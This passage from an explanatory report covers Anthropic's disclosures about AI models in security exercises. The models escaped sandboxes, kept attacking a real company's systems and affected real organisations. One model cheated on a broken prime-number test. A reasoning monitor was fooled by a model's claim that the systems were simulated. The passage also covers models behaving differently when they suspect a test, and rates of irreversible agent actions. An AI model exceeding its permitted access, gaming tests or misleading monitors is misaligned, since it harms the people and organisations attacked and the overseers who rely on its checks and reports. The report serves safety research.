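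Three rounds is a short gap in a job with hundreds of tool calls, and the reminder was still in context, not lost to compaction. This suggests that limits work better if the harness repeats them just before a risky action instead of stating them once at the start. The effect comes from one model in an extreme situation, though the two other incidents that Anthropic studied closely had the same pattern.

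Giving models a legitimate way to deal with a broken task also helped. The internal research model had lost its target because the test environment automatically shut the machine down after 24 hours, and it had no approved way to report that the exercise was broken. When Anthropic reran this point with a command for ending a faulty task without penalty, the model used it every time within four rounds. DeepSeek's cheating on the prime-number test fell similarly once it could report or repair the faulty test.

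The same model eventually decided to stop, but reruns made this less reassuring. When restarted from the moment it recognised a real company, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If each further ten actions carried the same independent chance, the model would need about 120 actions to have an even chance of stopping. Anthropic doesn't know whether the chances are independent, and if they aren't, the model might have continued indefinitely.

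Biased reasoning can also mislead a monitor. One of Anthropic's newer monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after the model has acted, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's conclusion that the systems were simulated. The auto mode classifier, which doesn't see that reasoning, would have blocked two of the three main incidents. In Anthropic's tests, its live blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour.

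### Other tests and newer models

The four incidents depended on someone's configuration error, but a similar incident did not. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a security exercise, again with the usual safeguards off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment, as Anthropic noted in its own disclosure nine days later.

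Later Claude models take severely harmful actions less often in reconstructions. In one simulated exercise with no permitted solution, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 took such an action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after writing that their surroundings were simulated. This was true, so the 30% may overstate how often they would do this on a real network. It could also understate it, if models behave better when a situation looks like a test. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reports a further decline with the model Anthropic released in November, again in controlled tests.

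Anthropic's pre-release tests had not shown how far Mythos 5 would go. The company had never tried a security exercise that both mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. It has since added tests for this behaviour, but expects that other gaps remain.

### How common are irreversible actions?

Security tests with the safeguards off differ greatly from ordinary use, where most of what agents do is harmless. In its February study, Anthropic classified 0.8% of a sample of 998,481 API tool calls, or about 8,000, as apparently irreversible. Many of these would have been what someone wanted, since sending an email to a customer counts as irreversible. About 80% of the sampled calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval.

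The figure is a share of actions, and a long job contains many. If irreversible actions were spread randomly, a job of 200 tool calls would have an 80% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.992<sup>200</sup>). But they probably cluster in certain kinds of work, such as answering customers, where every reply is irreversible. An agent that edits code may never take an irreversible action.

The sample can't show how much harm agents do. Anthropic looked at each call in isolation, so it could not tell whether a series of reversible steps had a permanent effect. It also could not tell whether the user had authorised an action or, in many cases, whether the action was real. Some of the riskiest-looking calls were attempts to steal data, and Anthropic believes many of these were tests. Privacy rules also prevented staff from checking Claude's labels against the underlying data.

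Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, where version control makes many mistakes easy to undo. Agents that make many calls count for more in such a sample than agents that make a few important ones. As agents spread into finance, medicine and customer service, the share of irreversible actions could rise even if the models make fewer mistakes.

After the break-ins, Anthropic searched for similar cases in about 481 million records of its own tests and training. An automatic scan found signs of internet access in 9.2 million of them. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but no others as serious. Few of the 481 million runs combined an open connection, a hacking task and no safeguards, so dividing four by the total would understate the risk under those conditions. An earlier search of 141,000 records had missed the fourth incident because it overlooked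 a set of runs that had internet access.
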